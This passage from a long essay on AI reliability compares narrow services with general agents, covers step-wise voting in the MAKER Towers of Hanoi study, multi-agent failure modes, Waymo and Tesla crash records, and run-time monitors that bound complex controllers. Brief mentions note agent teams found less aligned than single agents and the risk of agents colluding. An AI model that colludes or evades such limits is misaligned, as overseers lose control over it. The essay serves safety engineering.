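Drexler acknowledges that AI services bring ample risks and that his approach would reduce the problem of controlling general agents without solving it. People could use services to build dangerous agents. He also calls for more study of how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent. He discusses how developers could organise AI but does not establish how often such a collection would make mistakes.

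### Why general agents might win anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that users will prefer AI systems that act (agents) to systems that only advise (tools). For example, people want to reach their destination more than they want good directions to it. Having a person approve every action also slows the system down. If the expenses agent takes one second to judge a claim and a clerk takes a minute to confirm the decision, an infinitely fast agent would save only one second in 61.

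Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think and what experiment to try next. An agent can always choose only to give advice, so in principle it can match any tool and sometimes beat it. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when to hold back. For someone worried about reliability, the question is whether agents will meet that condition, because an agent that wrongly decides to act can do harm that a tool can't.

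These arguments are strong against a plan to have people approve everything, but weaker against the engineer's designs, because a frame-by-frame car is narrow and still steers and brakes without asking anyone. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also acknowledges that fear of rare disasters or correlated failures could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though it predicts that the pressure to adopt them will continue.

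Shapira goes further, arguing from computer chips. He expects general systems to replace narrow ones even in jobs that narrow ones do well. General chips replaced most special circuits with little or no loss of reliability. But the chip in a microwave oven runs one fixed program, which the user can't change. The equivalent in AI would be a general model confined to one job, which is close to what the engineer recommended. Even if all AI products come to use the same kind of general model, companies may still not give authority to an agent that accepts any goal.

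Some special-purpose circuits are also still in use. Shapira acknowledged in the thread that people still use chips designed only for mining Bitcoin, and he expected a goal-complete AI to design special hardware itself when that was the best solution. He saw special hardware as a way to save money, but the engineer replied that the issue was competent engineering.

The analogy also leaves out error correction. Stored and transmitted bits sometimes get lost or flipped, and computers are reliable partly because they detect and correct these errors. If AI is to become reliable the way chips did, it will need some way to do the same for errors in reasoning.

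### A thousand steps in a row

If each step of a 1,000-step task succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Giving each step to a separate agent doesn't by itself change this figure, but it creates a point after each step where the system can catch a mistake before the next step builds on it.

Checking each step can make a system more reliable. If a checker catches 99 of every 100 mistakes and the system redoes those steps correctly, an error rate of one in 1,000 steps falls to one in 100,000, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 99 per cent of the time.

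Another way is to vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, have the model answer the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table gives the results for p = 0.999.

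| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | 1,000 steps all right | 1 million steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0% |
| 2 | about 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 3 | about 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Requiring one answer to lead by three votes takes only slightly more than three answers per step on average, because the first three nearly always agree. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer doesn't need a thousand times as many votes per step.

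The steps have to be small for voting to be practical. If a less accurate model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task will contain no mistakes. A system that voted on complete attempts would need tens of thousands of them just to find a correct one. If it voted on each step instead, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead, it would finish the task correctly about 99.9 per cent of the time.

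Voting increases the error rate when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If the expenses agent misreads a certain tax form the same way 60 per cent of the time, voting with a required lead of three votes will select the wrong reading about 77 per cent of the time.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, most of whom work at the Cognizant AI Lab, tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but failed almost every time as the number of disks grew.

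The system, called MAKER, made a separate request to a language model for every move. Each request contained the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that didn't move the smallest disk. The model replied with its move and the new positions, which MAKER passed to the next request. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, fairly cheap OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

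MAKER accepted an answer only when it led by three votes, and discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. The researchers had noticed that long answers often contained muddled, repetitive reasoning. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, but the error rate rose to around one in ten for answers longer than about 700 tokens. With these precautions, MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

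The system succeeded because people already knew how to divide the task, and each part was easy. The researchers supplied the procedure, so the model never had to work out a strategy or decide which facts mattered. The positions of the 20 disks contained all the information it needed about the previous half a million moves, much as the record does for a car driven frame by frame. Every step also had one right answer, which made votes easy to compare.

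The errors were also close to independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times. Some errors in the full run were shared, though. One step needed 18 votes because several answers mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced such shared errors, whereas repairing their format with a program let more of them through.

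Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer could solve the puzzle perfectly with a few lines of code. They chose it to test whether a model could carry out a long procedure reliably, and it is a good test of that. But in practice, many procedures that people can specify this exactly don't need a language model. The harder question is whether the method works when the system has to find the steps itself. In a small trial, the researchers had agents propose ways to split up multiplication problems and vote on the proposals. The system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication also has known methods and exact answers, so the result is only a first step towards messier work.

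Meyerson and colleagues think that small steps would also make AI safer, because an agent that sees only one step has little influence and few chances to collude. This is an argument for the engineer's approach, even though the parts are general language models. They are narrow because each one receives little information and can do little with it.

### Failures between the parts

A system built from narrow parts can still fail when every part passes its tests. Suppose one part of the expenses system reads receipts and reports amounts in cents, while the part that makes payments expects euros. A lunch for 48.50 euros then becomes a payment of 4,850 euros. Each part does what its programmers intended, but they wrongly assumed that the other part used the same unit. A test that sends one receipt through the whole system would reveal the mistake.

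Other failures occur only when events happen in a particular order. Suppose two copies of an agent share a travel budget of 1,000 euros. Both check the budget before either updates it, so one approves a hotel for 700 euros and the other a flight for 600 euros. Each decision was correct given the information available, but together they exceed the budget by 300 euros.

*Global Coherence* (2026) studies failures of this kind, in which every agent is right but the team is wrong, and attributes them to missing information. If two situations look identical to an agent but require different answers, the agent can't be right in both, however well it reasons. In the paper's experiments, changing how the models produced their answers did not remove the failures, but making something responsible for the missing information did. In the travel example, one component could hold the budget and reserve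 the money before anyone approves a booking.

Leveson gives a physical example of the same problem, the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although no component had failed. She therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, which engineers can't establish by testing each part separately. Her point applies to the engineer's microcontrollers as much as to language models.

Teams of language models often have these problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a study in which Cemri and colleagues examined seven programs for running such teams, using more than 200 tasks. About 42 per cent of the failures came from poor specification or design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37 per cent came from misalignment between agents, including lost information and conflicting assumptions, and the rest came from faulty checking or stopping too early. *The Six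 Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that better models alone won't fix all these failures, because capable members can still fail in a badly designed organisation.

Voting can also become less reliable when the agents communicate. MAKER's voters never saw one another's answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research on teams that debate, in which pressure to agree could suppress a correct minority view. If five agents agree because they persuaded one another, their shared answer provides little more evidence than a single agent's.

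Dividing the work may not by itself make AI better behaved or easier to control either. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with teams that pursued business goals, and found that the teams were more effective but less aligned.

### One agent or several?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most careful comparison. It tested single agents and four kinds of team on the same tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All had the same tools and similar limits on computing. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams combined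 a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

The results depended on the task. In financial analysis, single agents succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time on average and centralised teams 63.1 per cent, because members could research different aspects of a company at once. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, the best teams 34.6 per cent and the independent teams 17 per cent. The planning steps depended on one another, and dividing them created unnecessary work. One agent looked up a recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the object, though only the crafting needed a separate agent. On software repairs, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than a single agent.

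Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to communication. A single agent has the whole history of the task, while a team has to compress that history into messages and use part of its computing budget to write and read them. They found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that pattern holds as models improve, single agents will be the better choice for more and more work, as Shapira's argument implies. The pattern didn't hold for office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63 per cent of the time but decentralised teams still did slightly better.

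The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams only 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra computing caused by coordination failures, not how much more often the teams failed. By the more direct measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On both measures, teams did better when something checked the work before passing it on. Some of the comparisons are rough because the software repairs and one other benchmark used only 20 tasks each. Newer models have also overtaken all nine in the study.

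Other studies tend to favor single agents. *ToMAS* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the simpler system generally performs better when both have the same budget. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

These comparisons don't directly test the engineer's claim, because the teams consisted of general language models. Splitting a job among several general agents adds messages and misunderstandings, but doesn't make any agent as simple as a microcontroller. The comparisons also measure how often systems complete difficult tasks, so they provide little evidence about rare, serious failures in routine work.

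An expenses company can use different designs for different jobs. Ordinary programs can convert currencies, add up totals and enforce the spending limit, since people know exactly how to do those jobs. A language model can judge whether an employee's explanation makes sense. That judgement doesn't divide well into smaller parts, because an explanation that seems reasonable when checked only against the receipt may seem false when checked against the rest of the trip.

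## What has self-driving shown about the two designs?

Both the engineer and Shapira used self-driving cars as an example. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and US regulators publish reports of their crashes.

### From separate parts to trained networks

Engineers divided early self-driving software into four parts: perception (finding the objects around the car), prediction, planning and control. They built and tested each part separately and decided what information it passed to the next. In an end-to-end system, developers instead train a single neural network to turn camera images into driving actions, with no hand-defined parts in between.

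Tesla used to build its software from separate parts because that was "so much easier to debug", its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The company switched to an end-to-end network because it found human values too difficult to write as code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives some of Elluswamy's examples, such as whether to steer around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would need a rule for every such trade-off, whereas the network learns from how people drive.

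Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has also moved away from the small, hand-designed record used by the engineer's frame-by-frame car. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), published by Waymo, says early systems had one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to read traffic lights, and argues that such software becomes impossible to maintain as it grows. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving, so the company's model learns during training what to record about each object.

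### What Waymo and Tesla run now

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three connected networks. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to quickly locate the objects around the car. A slower one, trained with Google's general-purpose model Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. The system is end-to-end in the sense that Waymo trains the three together, so a bad path leads to corrections in all of them.

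Waymo also keeps some of the old separation. Besides the information its networks learn to exchange, the system produces a structured description of objects and road layout, which engineers can compare with the actual scene. A separate layer of software in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a dangerous one. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, so it is more complicated than the thermal fuse the engineer admired. Waymo does follow another piece of the engineer's advice by distilling large models into smaller ones that can run in the car.

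Tesla's design is closer to a single network, but it has separate parts. On 21 November 2026 the company began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026), a model with about 3 billion parameters chooses the driving actions, and a second, with about 1 billion, draws a realistic picture of the surroundings for the driver. Both use the same processed camera images, but a clearly drawn pedestrian in the picture doesn't prove that the driving model took the pedestrian into account.

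Route planning is also only partly end-to-end. The car now learns from other Teslas how to start and finish a trip, and later versions will extend this to the whole route, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The main check on the network in a customer's car is the driver, who must watch the road at all times. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Elluswamy has said that customers' cars would have to join Tesla's fleet management and stay inside mapped boundaries before any could run without a driver. He expected this around the second quarter of 2027.

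### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo has published. The intervals are approximate and don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

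| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The improvement was largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 per cent and those that injured cyclists by 86 per cent. Rear-end collisions fell by only 48 per cent, from 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

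In most rear-end crashes involving a Waymo, the Waymo was probably the car in front. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at the more serious rear-end crashes of all the driverless companies from 2021 to 2024. Driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

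Waymo wrote the main analysis itself. Journal reviewers have checked its method, most recently in a paper covering 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data. Teoh and colleagues' check is more independent because they work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. They read the crash reports that companies filed between 2021 and 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and Austin had too few crashes for a useful comparison. The mileage figures still came from Waymo, since companies don't have to publish them.

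### Is the comparison fair?

Human drivers fail to report many crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate by assuming that about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in crashes were empty. Somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of relatively serious crashes involving driverless cars, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers, and empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of this gap. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's whole advantage, though, because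 its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell as much as injury crashes did.

The human average also includes many old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that Waymo's figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking, which older cars lack. But emergency braking mostly prevents a car from hitting the one in front, and Waymo's largest gains were at intersections. Waymo also cites its study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

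Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, although it has covered about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock said a fleet would need to drive without a death. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

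Waymo's record is strong evidence that a system built largely from trained networks can do a demanding job better than average human drivers, at least on city streets without much snow. The record leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

### Tesla's record

Tesla reports that over 12 months its customers' cars averaged 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD switched on, about nine times as far as the average US driver (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). That was only about three times as far as Teslas driven manually with active safety features on, a fairer comparison because the cars are alike. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the software was active at any point in the last five seconds before impact. No independent party has audited the figures.

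These figures measure the software and an attentive driver together. If FSD heads for a parked van and the driver brakes in time, Tesla's collision count doesn't change, but the same mistake in a driverless Waymo could cause a crash. The supervised record therefore can't show how safe Tesla's network would be on its own.

Federal reports give the number of crashes but not the miles driven. In July 2026 regulators recorded 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal. This was the highest monthly total so far, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic who writes as Motorhead (2026) counted 950 airbag crashes in the first nine months of the year and argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage. But the share of FSD miles driven off highways also rose, from 36 to 42 per cent. City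 streets are harder, so the crash rate could have risen even if the software hadn't got worse.

Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, would be a better comparison with Waymo. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) covers crashes up to January 2026. The news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by then, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* compares this with one crash every 98,000 miles for Waymo and one minor crash every 229,000 miles for the average American.

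Fourteen crashes are too few to give a precise rate. By the usual statistical method, the true figure could be between about 34,000 and 105,000 miles per crash, and Waymo's figure falls within that range. The comparison with human drivers is also unfair to both companies, because they must report minor collisions that most people would never report. But many of Tesla's robotaxis carried a safety monitor, who may have prevented other crashes.

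More recent figures don't settle the matter. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, a car built to be driverless, had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Whether that is a high number depends on how far the cars drove.

### How the two designs have failed

In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software had caused some to hit chains, gates and other barriers, CBS News reports. Tesla seems to have had trouble with thin obstacles too, since it promises better detection of chains in its release notes for version 15. Separate parts did not prevent this kind of failure, but they should make it easier to trace. If a Waymo drives into a chain, engineers can check whether the chain appeared in the system's description of the scene. Perception failed if the chain is missing; otherwise the fault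 lies in how the car chose its path.

Tesla announced a much broader repair. It retrained the network that processes camera images and said this had improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, without defining a critical intervention. One of its engineers added that the difference shows up only over millions of miles. An overall improvement of that size would save lives, but a regulator couldn't tell from it whether any particular fault had been fixed.

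Soon after Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, passengers filmed cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, and regulators contacted the company. Elluswamy had praised the end-to-end network for learning when a car may enter an empty oncoming lane. A network that learns such exceptions from examples can also apply them in the wrong place. Waymo's separate layer is supposed to catch illegal paths like these, although it could also misjudge when an exception is justified.

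Sometimes a company responds to a problem by keeping its cars out of the conditions that cause it. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found no crash in the Phoenix data that involved freeway construction, so the company apparently acted before the problem injured anyone there. A company can do this only if it controls the fleet and knows which conditions to avoid.

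Remote staff can make mistakes of their own. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for information about a confusing scene, but Tesla also lets its staff drive the car remotely. In July 2025 a safety monitor in Austin asked for help, and the remote operator drove the robotaxi over a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 miph. Because people were driving, these crashes should not be counted as errors by the neural network. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes both, based on crash reports that Tesla had previously asked regulators to redact.

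### What else could explain the difference

Waymo credits its architecture. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on one end-to-end system adds risk because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, as Tesla has in the opposite one.

Waymo and Tesla differ in much more than architecture. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, so they can measure the distance to a dark object that a camera barely shows. They also carry detailed maps of the streets they drive on. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and had years to correct mistakes in one city before adding the next. Any of these advantages might explain much of its record. Understanding AI suggests that the designs may differ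 less than either company admits, since Waymo's would look much like Tesla's without the network that combines its sensors.

A fair test would run both architectures with the same sensors on the same streets. Waymo's history comes closest, because the company changed its software while serving the same cities. But Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, since smaller groups would give less certain results. In Phoenix, the difference between the published totals for December 2025 and June 2026 implies about 12 injury crashes over the latest 23.5 million miles. That is roughly 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.58 before, but 12 crashes are too few to show whether the newer software is better.

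Crash data from other companies could help separate the effects of architecture and sensors, but IIHS could not calculate those companies' crash rates because only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. End-to-end networks might also be made easier to inspect. Motional, a driverless-car developer, has worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a method for translating a driving network's calculations into concepts that people can understand. If such methods work well enough, engineers may not have to give up as much capability to get a network they can debug.

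The self-driving record already counts against the engineer's strongest claim, that systems with surplus computing power will always be unreliable, if that claim covers large trained networks. It gives more support to the engineer's practical advice. Waymo gave its networks one job, limited where they could do it, distilled them and checked their output. The company also doesn't treat a low crash rate as sufficient, and requires a safety case before each release.

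The public seems less demanding. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae, although few passengers could know how its networks reach their decisions. This fits Shapira's forecast about the bus. Officials in some large cities still resist the service, but Infobae reports concerns about traffic disruption and lost jobs rather than crashes that nobody can explain.

### How far a driving model is from goal-complete AI

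A driving model accepts a destination and perhaps a preferred style of driving. It can't approve an expense claim or book a hotel. Tesla's model for choosing actions has 3 billion parameters, while the language models Thirumalai had in mind have trillions. Waymo's success therefore doesn't show that an AI able to pursue any goal would drive equally well.

Some of the components are becoming more general, as Shapira would expect. Tesla trained its new vision network on millions of internet videos and uses it in customers' cars, robotaxis and Optimus, its humanoid robot. The network has learned about far more than roads, but the system that uses it in a car can still only drive.

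Waymo has tried giving a general model a larger role in EMMA, a prototype built on Gemini that turned camera images directly into a driving plan. EMMA handled complicated scenes well, but it was poor at judging where objects were and needed a lot of computing power. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network of this kind is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

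In Waymo's current cars, the network trained with Gemini gives advice instead. It can interpret a police officer's hand signals at a crash, or recognise that a vehicle ahead is on fire. The lane beside a burning vehicle may be clear, so a system that only looked for free space might drive past the flames. The network can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo says such models are too slow to control a car in real time, so the faster networks handle the steering and braking. If the slower one mistook steam for smoke, the car might make an unnecessary detour, but the faster networks would still have to avoid any obstacles on the way.

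## Can backups and independent limits make up for an unreliable AI?

The engineer who answered Shapira had looked at the design of a water heater in which a microcontroller switches the heating element on and off. The microcontroller could fail and leave the element on, so the designer added a thermal fuse, which cuts the power if the heater gets too hot, whatever the microcontroller does. The engineer had also worked on a driverless car in which a microcontroller took control away from the AI under certain conditions.

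Shapira replied that the designer would probably have added the fuse even if a simpler circuit had controlled the element. If so, the fuse isn't evidence against complicated controllers. It may even support his position, because a controller doesn't need to be as reliable if something simpler prevents the worst outcome. A company might then be able to give authority to an AI it doesn't fully trust.

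### Using a simple part to control a complicated one

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Lui Sha explains the idea with programs that sort a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program is correct but can't prove it for a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast program if a small, verified component supervises it. This component lets the fast program reorder the items, but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the list is in order, which is easier than sorting it. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

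A steering command is harder to check, because nobody can always tell whether it is right. In Sha's Simplex design, a monitor therefore checks only whether the system would remain stable after carrying out a command from the complicated controller. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command and a simple, reliable controller can take over. Otherwise the system carries out the command, even though it may not be the right one.

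Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, but it also carries a simpler controller based on the Boeing 747's, which airlines had used for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler controller can handle. Such a design works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simpler controller, and the simpler controller responds in time and works correctly.

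### What a limit needs

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, because it keeps a system safe while it runs instead of relying on proof beforehand that the main controller is safe. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, applies it to aircraft functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way. One of its examples is an autopilot that uses machine learning. ASTM says the approach may not suit every case.

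*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the central rule of the draft standard. In every situation where the complicated function operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour, and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must develop it or forbid the complicated function from operating in that situation. The monitor and recovery function must also meet the level of assurance that the complicated function would otherwise have needed.

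In return, developers can update the complicated function with less need for new approval. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that verifying the safety limit does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex. An AI with such a limit would need much less retesting after each update, at least for the dangers the limit covers.

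Hobbs and colleagues describe how a limit of this kind saved a student pilot in May 2016. He passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

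The system could do this because it could measure the danger, had a safe state to fall back to and had enough time to get there. Time is easy to misjudge, because failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour can't avoid crashing, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. A car travelling at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 8 m/s², that is 25 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the car covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must start reacting at least 35 metres from the wall.

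The safe state depends on the machine. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup might fly it in circles instead. Engineers also have to predict how the machine will respond to the backup. If a car's brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed, a mathematical proof that it will stop in time no longer applies.

The F-16 system has a good record. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command says testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those tests resembled real emergencies, they can rule out a failure rate above about one in 560, by the rule of three. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

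### From a robotic arm to a courtroom

A robotic arm usually meets all three conditions. Sensors can measure how close a person is, and stopping is normally safe. Suppose the arm moves at 2 metres per second, the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the arm steadily to a stop in 0.2 seconds. In those 0.3 seconds the arm travels 40 centimetres, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 48 centimetres. The monitor must therefore start reacting while the person is at least 88 centimetres away.

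The engineer proposed an even simpler limit, bolting the arm to a fixed mount so that it could affect only what it could reach. But neither limit would stop an arm that fills pill bottles from putting the wrong pills in one. Run-time assurance for cars leaves a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focuses on local dangers such as collisions rather than on whether a high-level command would leave the car able to finish its mission.

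A payment limit also works well, because software can measure an amount exactly and the company can usually delay a payment. The limit has to act before the money leaves, since a bank transfer can be hard to reverse. With a limit of 500 euros per claim, an agent that processes 1,000 claims a day could still lose 500,000 euros daily, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total. If honest claims normally come to 30,000 euros a day, a daily limit of 40,000 would prevent a loss of that size, but not an extra 5,000 euros in wrongly approved claims every day. The software that enforces the limit should also take the amount from the payment itself, because if it relies on a figure from the agent, one misread receipt can make both the agent and the limit fail.

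Limits cover less of the danger in a hospital. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify that a patient will press the button sensibly, so the system has to be safe whatever the patient does. A maximum dose built into the pump would work just as well if an AI pressed the button. But an AI that chooses which drug to order can do harm with a normal dose if its diagnosis is wrong. Blocking the order isn't always safe either, because a patient with a severe infection may die without treatment. The fallback would have to be a doctor with enough time to take over.

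A court ruling meets hardly any of the conditions. No instrument measures injustice, and there is no neutral state to fall back to, because delaying a decision may keep an innocent defendant in jail or leave a dangerous one free. Maximum sentences and appeals can limit the harm from a bad ruling, but appeal judges have to consider the case themselves. A device that could recognise an unjust ruling would need much of a judge's ability, so it would not be simple.

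Independent limits therefore work best when a simple device can recognise the harm. Nobody can list every danger for an AI that accepts any goal, let alone provide a monitor and a safe state for each. Under the rule in F3269, such an AI could have authority only over the jobs that its limits covered.

### How much a backup adds

Even with a good limit, the AI's own reliability still matters. Suppose an AI gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the limit fails to stop one in 10,000 such commands. A dangerous command then gets through about once in 10 million hours. If the AI gives a dangerous command every hour, one gets through about every 10,000 hours, or 14 months. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system's safety, but not replace confidence in the main controller. An AI that kept triggering its limit would also be of little use,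 because the limit would keep interrupting its work.

When no simple limit exists, a company can use redundancy, giving the same job to more than one channel. For example, two AI models could check every expense claim, and either could block it. If each misses 1 per cent of fraudulent claims and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01 per cent of fraudulent claims (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

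Two similar models may both miss a fraud for the same reason, such as a forged stamp that neither recognises. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If each model misses 1 per cent of frauds, and a tenth of those misses have a common cause, both models miss the same 0.1 per cent of frauds. Their other misses coincide by chance in another 0.0081 per cent of cases (0.009 × 0.009). The total is about 0.11 per cent, nearly 11 times the 0.01 per cent rate for independent models.

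| Share of misses with a common cause | Frauds that both models miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 925 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |

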